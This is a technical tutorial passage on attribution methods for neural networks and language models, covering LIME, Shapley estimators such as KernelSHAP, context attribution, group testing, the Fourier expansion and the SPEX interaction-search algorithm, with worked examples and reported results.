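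But a variable can have a large Shapley effect even if the network ignores it. Suppose the network outputs $x_1$ and never uses $x_2$, and the correlation between them is still 0.8. Because $x_2$ helps predict $x_1$, it has a first-order index of 0.64 and a Shapley effect of 0.32. Its total index is correctly 0. However, total indices have the same weakness as conditional draws, because they would give 0 to both copies of the duplicated loan variable.

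## Masking random subsets and sharing out the credit

Leave-one-out gives misleading scores when variables can stand in for each other, and Sobol' indices measure how much an output varies without showing which variables raised or lowered it. Someone refused a loan wants to know how much each entry on the form counted for or against them, given the other entries. LIME and the Shapley value give each entry a positive or negative score. They hide many variables of a single input at once, in many combinations, and divide the effect on the output among the variables.

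### Fitting a linear model to random masks

Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in 2016. The investigator draws random masks for one input, replaces the hidden variables with baseline values, and records the output for each mask. They then fit a linear model that predicts the output from the mask. Let $z_i$ be 1 if a mask keeps variable $i$ and 0 if it hides it. With $m$ masks, the fit minimises

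$$\sum_{k=1}^{m} \pi(z^{(k)}) \Big( f(z^{(k)}) - \beta_0 - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \beta_i z_i^{(k)} \Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} |\beta_i|.$$

The coefficient $\beta_i$ is the score of variable $i$. The proximity weight $\pi$ is larger for masks that hide fewer variables. The last term, the Lasso penalty, sets small coefficients to exactly zero, which keeps the explanation short. Each query helps estimate all $n$ scores, whereas a leave-one-out query helps estimate only one.

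*TracLLM* (2025) points out that versions of LIME differ in their proximity weights, and the seven-switch example shows how much these weights affect the result. Suppose every switch is on in the input and off in the baseline, and the proximity weight $\pi$ falls by a constant factor for each switch that a mask turns off. With enough masks and no penalty, LIME gives the same result as if each switch stayed on with some probability $p$.

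| Switch | Score | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.9$ | $p$ close to 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$, $x_3$ | $p$ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| $x_4$, $x_5$ | $1 - p$ | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| $x_6$, $x_7$ | $1 - 2p$ | 0 | −0.8 | −1 |
| $x_8$ to $x_n$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When $p$ is close to 1, only masks that hide a single switch have much weight, so the scores approach those of leave-one-out. When $p$ is 0.5, all masks have equal weight, and the OR switches get credit, which they don't under leave-one-out. Nothing in LIME is a reason to prefer one column to another.

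### The Shapley value

The Shapley value does give a reason. In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley asked how players who earn a payoff together should divide it. In attribution, the players are the input variables, and the payoff $v(S)$ is the network's output when a mask keeps the variables in $S$ and replaces the rest. According to Sarpong and Commey, defining $v$, which includes choosing the baseline values, is often the most consequential decision in the procedure.

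Start from the baseline and restore the variables one at a time in a random order. The Shapley value of variable $i$ is the average change in the output when it is $i$'s turn:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big( v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big),$$

where $N$ is the set of all variables. The fraction in front of each difference is the probability that the variables in $S$, and no others, come before $i$.

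In the seven-switch example, $x_1$ always adds 1, so it scores 1. Switch $x_2$ adds 1 only if $x_3$ is already on, which happens in half of the orderings, so it scores ½, and so does $x_3$. Switch $x_4$ adds 1 only if it comes before $x_5$, so $x_4$ and $x_5$ also score ½ each. Switch $x_6$ adds 1 if it comes before $x_7$ and subtracts 1 if it comes after, so both score 0. The scores add up to 3, the difference between the output with all switches on and the output with all switches off.

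Shapley proved that only one way of scoring has all four of the following properties:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, the same property that Integrated Gradients has under the name of completeness.
- **Symmetry:** two variables that always have the same effect get the same score.
- **Dummy:** a variable that never has an effect gets zero.
- **Linearity:** the scores for a sum of functions are the sums of their scores.

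Linearity is what allowed us to treat the AND, the OR and the XOR separately.

The Shapley value gives every size of subset the same total weight. By a formula Guillermo Owen published in 1972, this is equivalent to averaging the LIME scores in the table over all values of $p$ from 0 to 1. The averages of $p$ and $1 - p$ are both ½, and the average of $1 - 2p$ is 0. Integrated Gradients gave the same scores because it followed the same path, raising all the switches together.

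Shapley values also work for the function that outputs 1 when at least two of three switches are on, where changing a single switch has no effect if you start with all of them on or all of them off. If the switches are turned on one at a time, the second one always changes the output. Each switch comes second in a third of the possible orderings, so each scores ⅓.

The formula uses the output for all $2^n$ masks, which takes a lot of computation, so investigators estimate the scores from a sample of masks.

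### Sampling orderings

Permutation sampling follows the definition directly. The investigator picks a random ordering, restores the variables in that order, and records each change. The first ordering takes $n + 1$ queries, and each later one takes $n - 1$ because every ordering starts and finishes at the same two inputs.

The error varies inversely with the square root of the number of orderings. In the seven-switch example, $x_2$ adds either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of ½, so 100 orderings give its score to within about 0.05. With 20 switches, 100 orderings take 1,902 queries, and halving the error takes 400 orderings, or 7,602 queries. *Adalina* (2026), a more recent Shapley estimator, has a bound on the number of queries that also grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error.

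The investigator can do much better on this example by also running each ordering backwards. If $x_2$ came before $x_3$ the first time, it comes after $x_3$ the second time, so the average of its two contributions is exactly ½. Mayer and Wüthrich prove in the preprint *Shapley Values* (2025) that a single ordering and its reverse give the exact Shapley values of any function whose interactions involve at most two variables. All the interactions in the seven-switch example are pairs, so 40 queries are enough for 20 switches.

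Investigators seldom know in advance that a network has no larger interactions. For the function that needs two of three switches, an ordering and its reverse both give all the credit to the switch in the middle of the ordering, so it takes other orderings to spread the credit among the switches.

Random orderings can also take more queries than leave-one-out. One example is the network that misbehaves only when 40 particular switches are on, if the investigator already has an input that triggers the misbehavior. Each of the 40 has a Shapley value of 1/40, but in any one ordering the last of them to come on gets all the credit, because only that switch changes the output. On average it takes about 171 orderings for each of the 40 to come last at least once. With 1,000 switches, that is about 171,000 queries, while leave-one-out finds all 40 in 1,001. LIME with $p = 0.5$ would almost certainly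 find none, because its random masks would almost never leave all 40 on.

### KernelSHAP

Permutation sampling uses each output to score only the variables restored just before and just after it. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee's KernelSHAP uses each output for every variable, as LIME does. It relies on the fact that Shapley values are also the solution to a regression problem. They minimise

$$\sum_{0 < |S| < n} \frac{1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n - |S|)} \Big( v(S) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i \Big)^2$$

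subject to the scores adding up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. This is LIME without the penalty, with a particular choice of proximity weights. The weights are largest for masks that keep very few or very many variables. With 20 variables, a mask that keeps one of them has nearly 50,000 times the weight of a mask that keeps ten.

KernelSHAP solves the same problem on a random sample of masks. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports tests on two decision trees, one that used all ten of its variables and one that used three out of 100. On both trees, regression with these weights was much more accurate than averaging over orderings.

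Mayer and Wüthrich prove that KernelSHAP's error also shrinks with the square root of the number of queries, and derive the constant, so an investigator can estimate how many queries a given accuracy requires. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) compares KernelSHAP with a provably unbiased version. In 250 runs on one prediction from census data, the original had almost no bias and much lower variance, which makes it the better choice in practice.

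These results describe what happens as the number of queries becomes large. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, give a guarantee for a limited budget. Their variant, Leverage SHAP, first picks the size of the mask at random, with every size equally likely, and then picks a random mask of that size. For a fixed accuracy, the number of queries it needs grows roughly in proportion to $n \log n$. With high probability, the resulting scores $\tilde\phi$ satisfy

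$$\|\tilde\phi - \phi\|^2 \le \varepsilon\, \gamma\, \|\phi\|^2,$$

where reducing $\varepsilon$ takes more queries, and $\gamma$ measures how badly even the best linear model fits the outputs. If the variables simply add up, $\gamma$ is zero. Strong interactions make it large, so the guarantee is weakest for the functions that are hardest to summarise with one score per variable.

Musco and Witter tested the method on eight datasets with 4 to 101 variables, using ten queries per variable. On the hardest dataset, the average squared error, relative to the size of the scores, was 0.118 for basic KernelSHAP, 0.023 for the optimised version in Lundberg's software, and 0.014 for Leverage SHAP. The models were collections of decision trees, so an algorithm could compute exact Shapley values for comparison. The guarantee also covers neural networks, but these error figures may not apply to them.

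### Why masks work better in pairs

Much of the gain over basic KernelSHAP comes from running each mask together with its complement, the mask that keeps exactly the variables the first one hides. In Musco and Witter's tests with different sample sizes, pairing alone cut the error by a factor of about four or more. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML, explain why. Any function of masks is the sum of an odd part and an even part:

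$$v_{\text{odd}}(S) = \frac{v(S) - v(S^c)}{2}, \qquad v_{\text{even}}(S) = \frac{v(S) + v(S^c)}{2},$$

where $S^c$ is the complement of $S$. The even part has no effect on Shapley values. To see this, take an ordering in which the variables in $S$ come before $i$. Restoring $i$ changes the even part by $v_{\text{even}}(S \cup \{i\}) - v_{\text{even}}(S)$. In the reversed ordering, $i$ takes the function from the complement of $S \cup \{i\}$ to the complement of $S$. The even part has the same values on complements, so it changes by the same amount in the opposite direction, and the two changes cancel. Sampling in pairs removes the even part, which would otherwise only add noise.

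OddSHAP, an estimator by Fumagalli and colleagues, fits a polynomial with only odd terms. They tested it on eight problems with 14 to 101 variables, at about 100 queries per variable, and it had the best average rank of 11 methods. On the largest problem, which took 11,126 queries, its mean squared error was 0.13, compared with 0.75 for Leverage SHAP and 2.7 for permutation sampling. It was slightly worse than RegressionMSR on a language network with 14 variables and an image network with 16. Those inputs are tiny, and at 100 queries per variable, a document with hundreds of sentences would need tens of thousands of queries.

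All these estimators decide how to sample before they see any outputs. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses each new pair of masks based on earlier results. It fits a statistical model that predicts the output for every untested mask, with an uncertainty for each prediction, then runs the pair expected to most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. An earlier version of this approach could take hours or days to choose its masks, and *ShapleyOG* cuts that time by a factor of up to 1,634. According to the preprint, it gives more accurate scores on average than fixed sampling in the same total time, when a query takes at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand queries are enough. For faster networks, running extra random masks may be a better use of the time.

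### Finding the passages behind an answer

Language models often answer questions from retrieved documents, and users may want to know which sentences an answer came from. Each query runs a large model, so even leave-one-out's $n + 1$ queries can be too many.

If only a few sentences matter and their effects add up, random masks can find them with far fewer than $n$ queries, where $n$ is the number of sentences. There are about 255 billion ways to choose 5 sentences out of 500, and about 38 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify the right combination. Doubling the document to 1,000 sentences requires only five more. For the same reason, the number of masks the Lasso needs is roughly proportional to $k \log n$ when $k$ of the $n$ sentences matter. If $k$ grows with the length of the document, most of this saving disappears.

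ContextCite, which Benjamin Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies this idea to passages. It removes random sets of sentences, measures how likely the model still is to produce its original response, and fits a Lasso with equal proximity weights. *TracLLM* found that ContextCite's performance was suboptimal on long contexts.

In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) choose the masks adaptively. They treat each sentence as a slot machine in a multi-armed bandit problem, where a gambler must divide a limited number of plays between machines that have paid well and machines that might pay better. The algorithm estimates each sentence's contribution and tracks how uncertain that estimate is. In each round, it draws a plausible contribution for every sentence, shows the model only the sentences whose draws are positive,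 and updates its estimates from the response's log-probability. It gradually stops showing sentences that seem useless, but still occasionally tries uncertain ones.

The study appeared in the peer-reviewed Findings of ACL 2026. It used Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, and 10,000 examples from each of three datasets. The table shows results for HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages. The numbers measure how similar the response remained after the top-ranked sentence was removed, so lower is better.

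| Queries | Bandit | SHAP | ContextCite |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 0.525 | 0.668 | 0.605 |
| 40 | 0.509 | 0.562 | 0.601 |
| 60 | 0.511 | 0.527 | 0.598 |

The bandit's advantage over SHAP was large at 20 queries and small at 60. On news summaries, the two were almost equal at 40 queries. Pan and colleagues suggest that ContextCite performs poorly because the Lasso needs more samples, but ContextCite's scores hardly improved between 20 and 60 queries. ContextCite also used a different measure of the model's response, so its scores aren't fully comparable with the others.

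They also tested 200 HotpotQA questions for which people had marked the supporting sentences. With 40 queries, the bandit's top sentence was a marked one 78% of the time, compared with 68% for SHAP and 5.5% for random guessing. They didn't compare the bandit with leave-one-out, though, which would have needed at most 41 queries because each question came with at most 40 sentences.

Picov and Goru (2026) claim in their preprint *RoPE-LIME* that the number of masks they need grows only logarithmically. They set it to $c \log K$, where $c$ and $K$ depend on the number of sentences $M$. But in their best settings $c$ is proportional to $M$, so the number of masks grows slightly faster than the number of sentences. For 11 sentences, the method uses about 21 masks if the logarithm is natural, while leave-one-out uses 12 queries. On 99 HotpotQA questions with 9 to 11 sentences, the method ranked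 a supporting sentence above an irrelevant one 62% of the time, compared with 50% for leave-one-out, which is no better than chance. Picov and Goru chose the best setting for each group of questions using those same questions, which inflates the method's result.

RoPE-LIME saves queries to the original model by generating one response with GPT-4o-mini and computing all the scores with a smaller open model, Qwen-8B. The scores show which sentences make that response likely for Qwen-8B, but GPT-4o-mini may rely on different sentences.

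Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, remove the dependence on $n$, but they need white-box access. Their preprint estimates all $n$ leave-one-out scores to within an error proportional to $\varepsilon$, using a number of model evaluations proportional to $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$. They let each token fade out, making the output a smooth function of how far each token has faded, and expand this function as a Taylor series around the full prompt. One backward pass gives the first-order effect of every token exactly. For the higher-order terms, they fade all the tokens in a random direction and use backward passes to measure how every token's gradient changes. Averaging over several directions isolates the effect of removing each token alone. They then directly test the few tokens whose estimates are least certain.

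The guarantee requires the network to be stable, meaning the terms of the series shrink quickly and their overall size doesn't grow with the prompt. This limits the sum of the tokens' squared first-order effects, so the number of tokens with large effects can't keep growing as the prompt gets longer. Liaw and colleagues found that the terms shrink as expected in Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, and tested the algorithm on a small retrieval task. They also proved that no algorithm with the same kind of access can do substantially better. Because the algorithm estimates leave-one-out scores, two copies of the same fact can still both score close to zero.

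### What one score per variable leaves out

An investigator with unlimited queries could compute the Shapley values of the seven-switch example exactly. Switches $x_2$ to $x_5$ all score ½, so predicting what each pair of switches contributes from these scores gives the same answer for the AND and the OR.

| Switches on in the pair | Sum of scores | AND | OR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
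| One | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The prediction is wrong for both the AND and the OR whenever exactly one switch is on. With everything on, $x_2$ is necessary and $x_4$ is not, but their scores are identical. This is because the AND and the OR differ only in their even parts, which do not affect Shapley values.

The result is worse for the XOR. Its switches, $x_6$ and $x_7$, score 0 like the idle switches, even though flipping either one alone changes the output at every setting. They score 0 because flipping both never changes the XOR's value, which makes it an even function. More queries only bring the estimates closer to these numbers.

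A linear model fitted to uniformly random masks has the same limit. The first-order Sobol' indices of the seven-switch example add up to 4/7, so the best linear model explains 4/7 of the variance, however many masks are used. Pan and colleagues argue that their bandit captures interactions, even though it assumes that contributions are additive, because it keeps a matrix of which sentences it has shown together. But the algorithm doesn't use the model's responses to update this matrix, so the responses can affect it only by changing which masks are chosen later.

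The Lasso seems to reach the same ceiling on real language models. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) fitted it to masked inputs on four tasks, including film reviews of 256 to 512 words, classified by the small language model DistilBERT, and HotpotQA questions with 64 to 128 sentences, answered by Llama-3.1-8B. The budgets ranged from two to eight times $n \log_2 n$ queries, or 9,216 to 36,864 for 512 words. They measured how well each fit predicted the output for 1,000 new masks. The Lasso's accuracy levelled off as the budget grew, while a method that also fits interactions continued to improve on the same masks.

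## Searching for a few important combinations

A single score per variable can't describe the XOR in the seven-switch example, however many masks an investigator runs. Scoring every pair and larger group too would solve this, but 1,000 variables form about 8.3 trillion groups of up to five. The search becomes feasible if the function is sparse, meaning that only a few of these groups matter, and the investigator can find them without testing every group.

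### Group testing

The simplest version of this idea comes from medicine. In 1943, the United States Army was screening large numbers of recruits for syphilis, which few of them had. Robert Dorfman pointed out that year that a laboratory could test a mixture of blood samples from many men, because a negative result would clear the whole group. Dorfman's idea led to a more general problem, which *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2019) describes as finding $k$ "defective" items among $n$ with as few group tests as possible.

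Suppose exactly one of 1,000 input variables determines an output. The investigator replaces 500 of them with baseline values. If the output changes, the decisive variable is among those 500. Otherwise, it is among the rest. Each query halves the candidates, so ten queries are enough, whereas testing the variables one at a time can take up to 1,000.

Halving also works when several variables are decisive. Suppose the network misbehaves only when 40 particular switches out of 1,000 are on, and the investigator already has an input that triggers the misbehaviour. Turning off any group that contains at least one of the 40 stops the misbehaviour. The investigator can therefore find one of the 40 by halving, leave it on, and repeat the search among the other switches. This takes at most about 440 queries, while leave-one-out takes 1,001. No method based on yes-or-no answers can guarantee success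 with fewer than 239 queries, because there are about $2^{238}$ ways to choose 40 switches out of 1,000.

When $k$ is small compared with $n$, the minimum is roughly $k \log_2(n/k)$. According to *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing* (2018), this holds even if the investigator must choose all the groups in advance. Choosing them in advance lets a computer run the queries to a neural network in parallel.

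All of this works only if every group that contains a decisive variable gives a signal. In the seven-switch example with every switch on, turning off $x_1$ lowers the output by 1 and turning off $x_6$ raises it by 1. Turning off both leaves the output at 3, so the investigator would wrongly rule out both. Turning off $x_4$ without $x_5$ also gives no signal.

Noise also makes a halving search less reliable. If 5% of the answers are wrong, all ten steps of a search are right only 60% of the time, and one wrong answer sends the rest of the search into the wrong half. Asking each question three times and taking the majority raises the success rate to 93%, provided the errors are independent. *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing via Noisy Binary Search* (2021) shows that more careful versions of halving can stay close to the minimum number of tests in some settings. But a network usually gives the same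 output for the same input. The noise comes mostly from the combined effect of all the other variables, so the investigator has to vary those between repeats.

### Compressed sensing

A network's output is usually a number, which contains more information than a yes or no. Compressed sensing uses these numbers to recover many effects at once, as long as most of them are zero. The Lasso, which ContextCite uses to score sentences, is a standard way to do this.

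To see why so few queries can be enough, suppose the seven-switch example had 1,000 switches instead, and the investigator runs $N$ random masks that each keep about half of them. For each switch, they subtract the average output when it is off from the average when it is on. This difference is about ½ for $x_2$. For an idle switch it is random error, with a standard deviation of $2\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the output. The largest of $n$ such errors is about $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ standard deviations. With 800 masks, the largest error is about ¼, so $x_2$ stands out from every idle switch. With a million switches, $\ln n$ doubles, so 1,600 masks keep the largest error at about ¼.

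The difference for $x_6$ and $x_7$ is zero, but treating each pair of switches as an extra variable would reveal them. This doesn't require many more queries, since the number of queries depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates. Including all groups of up to $d$ variables gives roughly $n^d$ candidates, whose logarithm is only $d \log n$.

The main obstacle is computation. With 1,000 variables and groups of up to five, a few thousand queries might contain enough information to pick out the right groups, but the Lasso would have to handle 8.3 trillion candidates. Many small effects also make the search harder, because they increase $\sigma$ as noise does.

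### Learning functions of a few variables

Computer scientists study a stricter form of sparsity, in which the output depends on only $k$ of the $n$ variables but can depend on them in any way. They call such a function a $k$-junta. The seven-switch example is a 7-junta if we allow outputs other than 0 and 1.

A junta is much easier to learn if the learner can choose which inputs to query. The learner starts with any two inputs that have different outputs, then queries a third, made by copying the second input's values into the first for half of the variables on which they differ. Its output must differ from at least one of the other two outputs. The learner keeps that pair of inputs, which differs on half as many variables, and repeats. After about $\log_2 n$ queries, the two inputs differ on a single variable, and that variable must matter.

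Unlike group testing, this method works for AND, OR and XOR. It even makes parity easy, since half of all random pairs have different outputs. But the investigator must first find a pair with different outputs, which takes about a trillion queries for the 40-switch condition.

*Quantum Algorithms for Learning and Testing Juntas* (2007) proves that any method for learning $k$-juntas in general needs a number of queries at least proportional to $2^k + \log n$. The first term comes from the table of outputs, which has one entry for each of the $2^k$ settings of the relevant variables, and the second comes from working out which variables are relevant. For $n = 1{,}000$, the sum is about 1,034 when $k = 10$ and over a trillion when $k = 40$.

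Known algorithms take much longer to find the relevant variables when an investigator can't choose the inputs and has only a record of random ones. For $k$ relevant variables among $n$, Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, gives running times of about $n^k$ from random examples, compared with times polynomial in $n$ and $2^k$ from chosen queries. The best known algorithms for uniformly random examples take roughly $n^{0.7k}$ and $n^{0.6k}$ steps, according to *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* (2025). For ten relevant variables among 1,000, even $n^{0.6k}$ is $10^{18}$ steps.

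Monotone functions, such as AND and OR, are an exception. Turning a switch on never lowers their output. Every relevant variable in these functions affects the average output, so an investigator can find the variables one by one.

Parity is the opposite case, and noise makes it much harder. Without noise, each random example gives an equation for whether an odd or even number of the relevant switches are on, and about $n$ such equations identify those switches by ordinary algebra. But a few wrong answers make the equations inconsistent, and every known method for finding a small parity from noisy random examples takes time that grows as $n$ raised to a multiple of $k$.

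Real networks aren't exact juntas either. Nearly every pixel has some effect on the output, so almost any two pictures have slightly different outputs, and repeatedly halving the set of pixels where they differ may lead to one that barely matters. The investigator needs to find a few large effects among many small ones.

### The Fourier expansion

The Fourier expansion turns the XOR from the hardest part of the seven-switch example into one of the simplest. As before, $v(S)$ is the output when a mask keeps only the variables in $S$. We can write any such function as a sum of parities:

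$$v(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|} F(T), \qquad F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, v(S).$$

Here $T$ runs over all sets of variables, and $|S \cap T|$ is the number of variables in $T$ that the mask keeps. The sign is positive if this number is even and negative if it is odd. The coefficient $F(T)$ therefore measures how strongly the output follows the parity of $T$. There are $2^n$ coefficients, one for each set.

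In the seven-switch example, only nine of them are nonzero, whatever $n$ is.

| Set $T$ | Coefficient $F(T)$ |
|---|---:|
| Empty set | 2 |
| {1} | −½ |
| {2}, {3}, {4}, {5} | −¼ each |
| {2, 3} | ¼ |
| {4, 5} | −¼ |
| {6, 7} | −½ |

The coefficient of the empty set is the average output. A single variable's coefficient is −½ times the average effect of keeping it, which is why $x_1$ has a coefficient of −½. If we square each of the eight coefficients other than the empty set's and divide by the variance of 7/8, we get the Sobol' indices. Unlike the indices, the coefficients have signs that distinguish the AND pair from the OR pair. An investigator who has all nine coefficients can reproduce the output for every mask.

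Sparsity depends on the choice of expansion. An AND of 40 switches is a single term in an expansion in ANDs, but its Fourier expansion has $2^{40}$ nonzero coefficients, each of size $2^{-40}$. However, calculating the AND term for a set of $d$ variables means adding and subtracting $2^d$ outputs. If each output has an independent error of size $\sigma$, the error in the result is $2^{d/2}\sigma$, or $32\sigma$ for ten variables. Errors tend to cancel in a Fourier coefficient because it is an average.

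### How SPEX finds the large coefficients

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses this expansion to search for interactions in inputs with around 1,000 words or sentences. Its algorithm finds the large Fourier coefficients without listing all the candidates. It chooses masks so that the network's outputs on the masked inputs mix the coefficients in a way the algorithm can later undo.

The algorithm starts with $b$ random patterns, each containing about half the variables. It builds a mask from every combination of these patterns, keeping a variable if it appears in an odd number of the patterns in that combination. With $b = 8$, this gives 256 masks. A Fourier transform of the outputs for these masks gives 256 numbers, which we can think of as bins.

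Each bin contains the sum of many coefficients, about $2^{992}$ of them for 1,000 variables. The coefficient for a set $T$ goes into a bin according to whether $T$ shares an odd or even number of variables with each of the eight patterns. If nearly all coefficients are close to zero, many bins will contain just one large coefficient, and the value of each of those bins will be roughly that coefficient.

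Sometimes two large coefficients land in the same bin, which happens with probability 1/256 for any two sets. If a bin in the seven-switch example contains only the coefficients of {1} and {6, 7}, its total is −½ − ½ = −1. An investigator can't tell from this number alone that there are two coefficients, or which sets they belong to.

To find out, the algorithm picks a group of variables and flips them in all 256 masks, hiding those that were kept and keeping those that were hidden. This reverses the sign of $F(T)$ if $T$ contains an odd number of the flipped variables, and leaves it unchanged otherwise. If a bin contains only one large coefficient, the bin's sum either stays the same or changes sign. If {1} and {6, 7} share the bin, flipping $x_6$ changes the sum to −½ + ½ = 0, which reveals the collision.

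Shifts can also identify the variables in $T$. Flipping one variable at a time would reveal them all but take 1,000 shifts. If $T$ is a single variable, ten shifts are enough. The investigator numbers the variables in binary and, for each binary digit, flips every variable with a 1 in that position. The pattern of sign changes gives the binary number of the variable in $T$. This is a form of group testing in which each test shows whether a group contains an odd number of the variables in $T$.

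For larger sets, SPEX takes its groups from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code. The code can identify any set of up to $t$ variables from about $t \log_2 n$ shifts. Small coefficients in the same bin sometimes make a sign wrong, but the code can correct some of these errors. Decoding succeeds if the size of the set plus the number of wrong signs is at most $t$. With $t = 5$, the algorithm can identify a pair even if three signs are wrong. SPEX accepts the result only if the decoded set belongs in that bin and the shifted values closely match the predicted pattern.

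The algorithm repeats the procedure with $C = 3$ independent collections of patterns. Two sets that collide in one collection will probably fall in different bins in another. Once the algorithm has decoded {1} in the second collection, it can subtract that set's coefficient, −½, from the bin that {1} and {6, 7} share in the first, leaving only the coefficient of {6, 7}. Removing one coefficient often makes another readable, so the algorithm continues until it can decode no more. Researchers call this message passing, because the algorithm passes each estimate from the bin where it decoded the coefficient to the other bins that contain it.

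### The number of queries

SPEX runs $2^b$ masks for each shift, uses about $t \log_2 n$ shifts, and does this for $C$ collections, so the total is approximately

$$C \cdot 2^b \cdot t \cdot \log_2 n.$$

With $C = 3$, $b = 8$, $t = 5$ and $n = 1{,}000$, this comes to $3 \times 256 \times 5 \times 9.97$, or about 38,000 queries. The actual number is higher because a BCH code's length has to be one less than a power of two and fit both the variables and the shifts. A length of 1,023 leaves room for only 973 variables, so the algorithm uses the next length up, 2,047, which requires 55 shifts. Adding the unshifted masks gives $3 \times 256 \times 56 = 43{,}008$ queries.

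Doubling the number of variables adds only about 3,800 queries. But $b$ has to grow with the number of large coefficients, and raising $b$ by one doubles the total number of queries. If every word in a 1,000-word document had a substantial effect of its own, 256 bins would be far too few.

All the masks are fixed in advance, so a computer can run them in parallel. For a small classifier that runs 1,000 queries a second, 43,008 queries take 43 seconds. For a large language model, that many queries may take too much computation to explain a single answer, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge.

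### What SPEX recovered

Kang and colleagues tested the algorithm on DistilBERT's classifications of 160 film reviews and on Llama-3.2-3B's answers to 100 questions from each of two reading tests, HotpotQA and DROP. They treated each sentence as a variable in HotpotQA and each word as a variable in DROP, which requires operations such as counting and sorting.

They measured how well the recovered coefficients predicted the outputs for 10,000 new random masks, using $R^2$, the fraction of the variance in the outputs that the predictions explain. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. The table compares SPEX with either LIME or the Banzhaf value, whichever did better. Both give each variable one score. The Banzhaf value is related to the Shapley value but weights all masks equally.

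| Input | SPEX | One score per variable | Coefficients recovered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 370 |
| Reviews, 128–255 words | 0.82 | 0.63 | 114 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | 82 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 77 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 | 36 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | 108 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | 73 |

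Interactions clearly improve the predictions, but the near-perfect score on the shortest reviews isn't evidence of an efficient search. For inputs of up to 14 variables, the planned number of queries is larger than the number of possible masks. SPEX also kept 37% of all possible coefficients for these reviews, which is not sparse.

On long inputs, a few dozen coefficients explain roughly half to three-quarters of the variance, which is impressive for 1,000 words but leaves a quarter to half unexplained. The number of recovered coefficients also falls as the inputs get longer. This is probably because long reviews have more small effects, which make the large ones harder to decode, rather than because they have fewer interactions than short reviews.

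Methods that list every candidate do about as well where they are feasible. For HotpotQA questions with 16 to 31 sentences, a method that included all groups of up to three sentences reached 0.72, compared with 0.67 for SPEX. Kang and colleagues suggest that a better version of their algorithm would choose between listing the candidates and decoding them, depending on the length of the input.

The supporting sentences that people marked in HotpotQA provide another check on SPEX. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction it found was among exactly the three annotated sentences. SPEX also recovered more annotated sentences than two other interaction methods, with fewer queries. But *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the annotations only list the relevant sentences, so they can confirm that SPEX found the right ones but not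 that it correctly described how they combine. It also notes that researchers have tested the method on only a handful of datasets.

A more direct test altered the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever would redirect a runaway trolley away from people on the track. In the altered version, the trolley is already heading away from them, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini still answered incorrectly 92% of the time. Shapley values attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found an interaction that combined both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever".

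A later account, *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026), reports that replacing "trolley" with synonyms such as "tram" made little difference, but replacing all four words reduced the failure rate almost to zero. This is good evidence for the interaction because the rewording changes the model's answer without using the masks that produced the explanation. Replacing four other words would show whether these particular words matter or whether any similar amount of rewording would help.

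### ProxySPEX

Butler and colleagues developed ProxySPEX, which predicts masked outputs as well as SPEX does with about a tenth as many queries. It needs fewer because it also assumes hierarchy, meaning that a strong interaction usually comes with strong effects from smaller sets of the same variables. If {2, 3} has a large coefficient, for example, then {2} and {3} probably do too.

The algorithm runs the network on uniformly random masks and fits gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. A decision tree predicts an output by applying a series of tests, such as whether a mask keeps $x_2$. Boosting adds up many small trees, each correcting the errors left by earlier ones. The rest of the calculation uses the trees in place of the network, so it requires no more queries.

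The coefficients come directly from the structure of the trees. A leaf, where a tree makes its prediction, has a single coefficient for the empty set. Suppose a node splits on variable $i$, with one branch for masks that hide it and another for masks that keep it. If the coefficients of a set $T$ in the two branches are $a$ and $c$, then at the node

$$F(T) = \frac{a + c}{2}, \qquad F(T \cup \{i\}) = \frac{a - c}{2}.$$

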